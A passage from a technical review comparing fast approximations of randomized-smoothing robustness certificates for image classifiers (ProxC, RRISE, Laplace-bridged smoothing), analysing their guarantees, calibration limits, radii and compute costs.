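**ProxC allows a controlled share of false approvals.** Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of the votes with a test that checks whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they first run the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled pictures. ProxC still uses 50 votes to choose the label, so it needs 51 passes instead of 2,000.

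Ordinary smoothing limits the chance of error for each picture separately. ProxC guarantees only that the program approves a changed prediction at most 5% of the time, averaged over future pictures and the choice of calibration pictures. Some classes may have a higher error rate than others. But the guarantee covers attacked pictures, as long as the original pictures come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

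The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the 5% is a share of all pictures, not only the approved ones. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the method approves only 29% of pictures at radius 0.5, so the guarantee would allow about one in six approvals to be wrong. The measured rate of wrong approvals was much lower, at 0.26% of all pictures.

ProxC also works best at small radii. Its certified accuracy is 48.5% at radius 0.14, against 56.1% for full smoothing, but 28.0% against 47.6% at radius 0.5. At 0.75 it certifies nothing. The calibration rule explains why. For n calibration pictures, noise level σ and radius r, the threshold has to satisfy

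(1 + false approvals) / (n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

At σ = 0.5 and r = 0.75, the right-hand side is 0.0008. With 500 calibration pictures, the left-hand side is at least 1/501, or about 0.002, even if there are no false approvals, so no threshold that approves any pictures can meet the condition. Radius 1 would need about 7,500 calibration pictures. A variant that uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration picture reaches radius 0.75. With the denoising pipeline, it approves 38.9% of pictures at that radius, compared with 59.8% for full smoothing.

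ProxC is safer as a first filter, with the full certificate run on every picture it rejects. This approves as large a share of pictures as the full method, but it still takes 829 passes per picture on average at radius 0.14, and the pictures approved by the filter have only the weaker guarantee.

**RRISE's guarantee covers typical pictures but not attacked ones.** *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the smoothed classifier's vote shares from the clean picture. It uses a separate calibration set to find a correction δ such that the surrogate's top probability minus δ is usually no higher than the true vote share. Each new certificate then takes one pass through the surrogate.

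"Usually" means with a set probability, 75% in the main experiments, for a picture drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set. Up to a quarter of the bounds may therefore be too high. Park and colleagues allowed ordinary smoothing the same 25% error, and the surrogate's certified accuracy at radius 0 was within 0.84 points of ordinary smoothing's on all four datasets. This is a fair comparison of the two methods, but the results can't be compared with those certified at the usual 0.1% error.

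A more serious limitation is that the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, while the program returns the surrogate's prediction. If the bound is correct for a clean image, the two classifiers agree on that image, and the smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same throughout the certified ball, but the surrogate's prediction is not guaranteed to. An attacker can therefore target the surrogate directly, and the attacked image no longer comes from the calibration distribution.

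The correction δ also makes large radii difficult to certify. The surrogate's probability can't exceed 1, so the largest possible radius is σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ). At σ = 0.5, a radius of 1 requires δ to be at most 0.023, and a stricter error allowance increases δ. The experiments used σ = 0.25 or 0.10 and didn't include full ImageNet.

The method saves computation only after issuing many certificates, because training requires 10,000 votes on every training image. It starts to use less computation overall than ordinary smoothing after about 50,000 certificates on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on Tiny-ImageNet, roughly the number of training images in each. By the same reasoning, it would need more than a million on ImageNet.

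**Laplace-bridged smoothing gives up the guarantee.** Lin and colleagues approximate the network as linear around the picture to estimate how noise changes its class scores. They convert the estimate into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities, and draw 100,000 samples from it. This sampling takes little compute, and certification takes 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, the method cut the time for one network from 691 seconds to 1.4.

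The confidence interval accounts for sampling error in the Dirichlet distribution, but not for the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on one part of this difference, but it holds only for small variation in the scores, and they don't calculate its constant. Their theorem starts from the linear approximation, so it doesn't cover the approximation's error. This error could be large, because noise at σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of about 28, far beyond the small changes for which a linear approximation is reliable.

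On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, they report 75.2% certified accuracy at radius 1 for a network trained without noise. Ordinary smoothing of such a network, with 100,000 real votes, certifies 0.0% at that radius and only 8.4% at radius 0. A radius of 1 requires a true vote share of at least 97.7%, and real voting would have detected nearly every picture with that share. The claimed lower bounds on the vote share must therefore be false for about three quarters of the test pictures.
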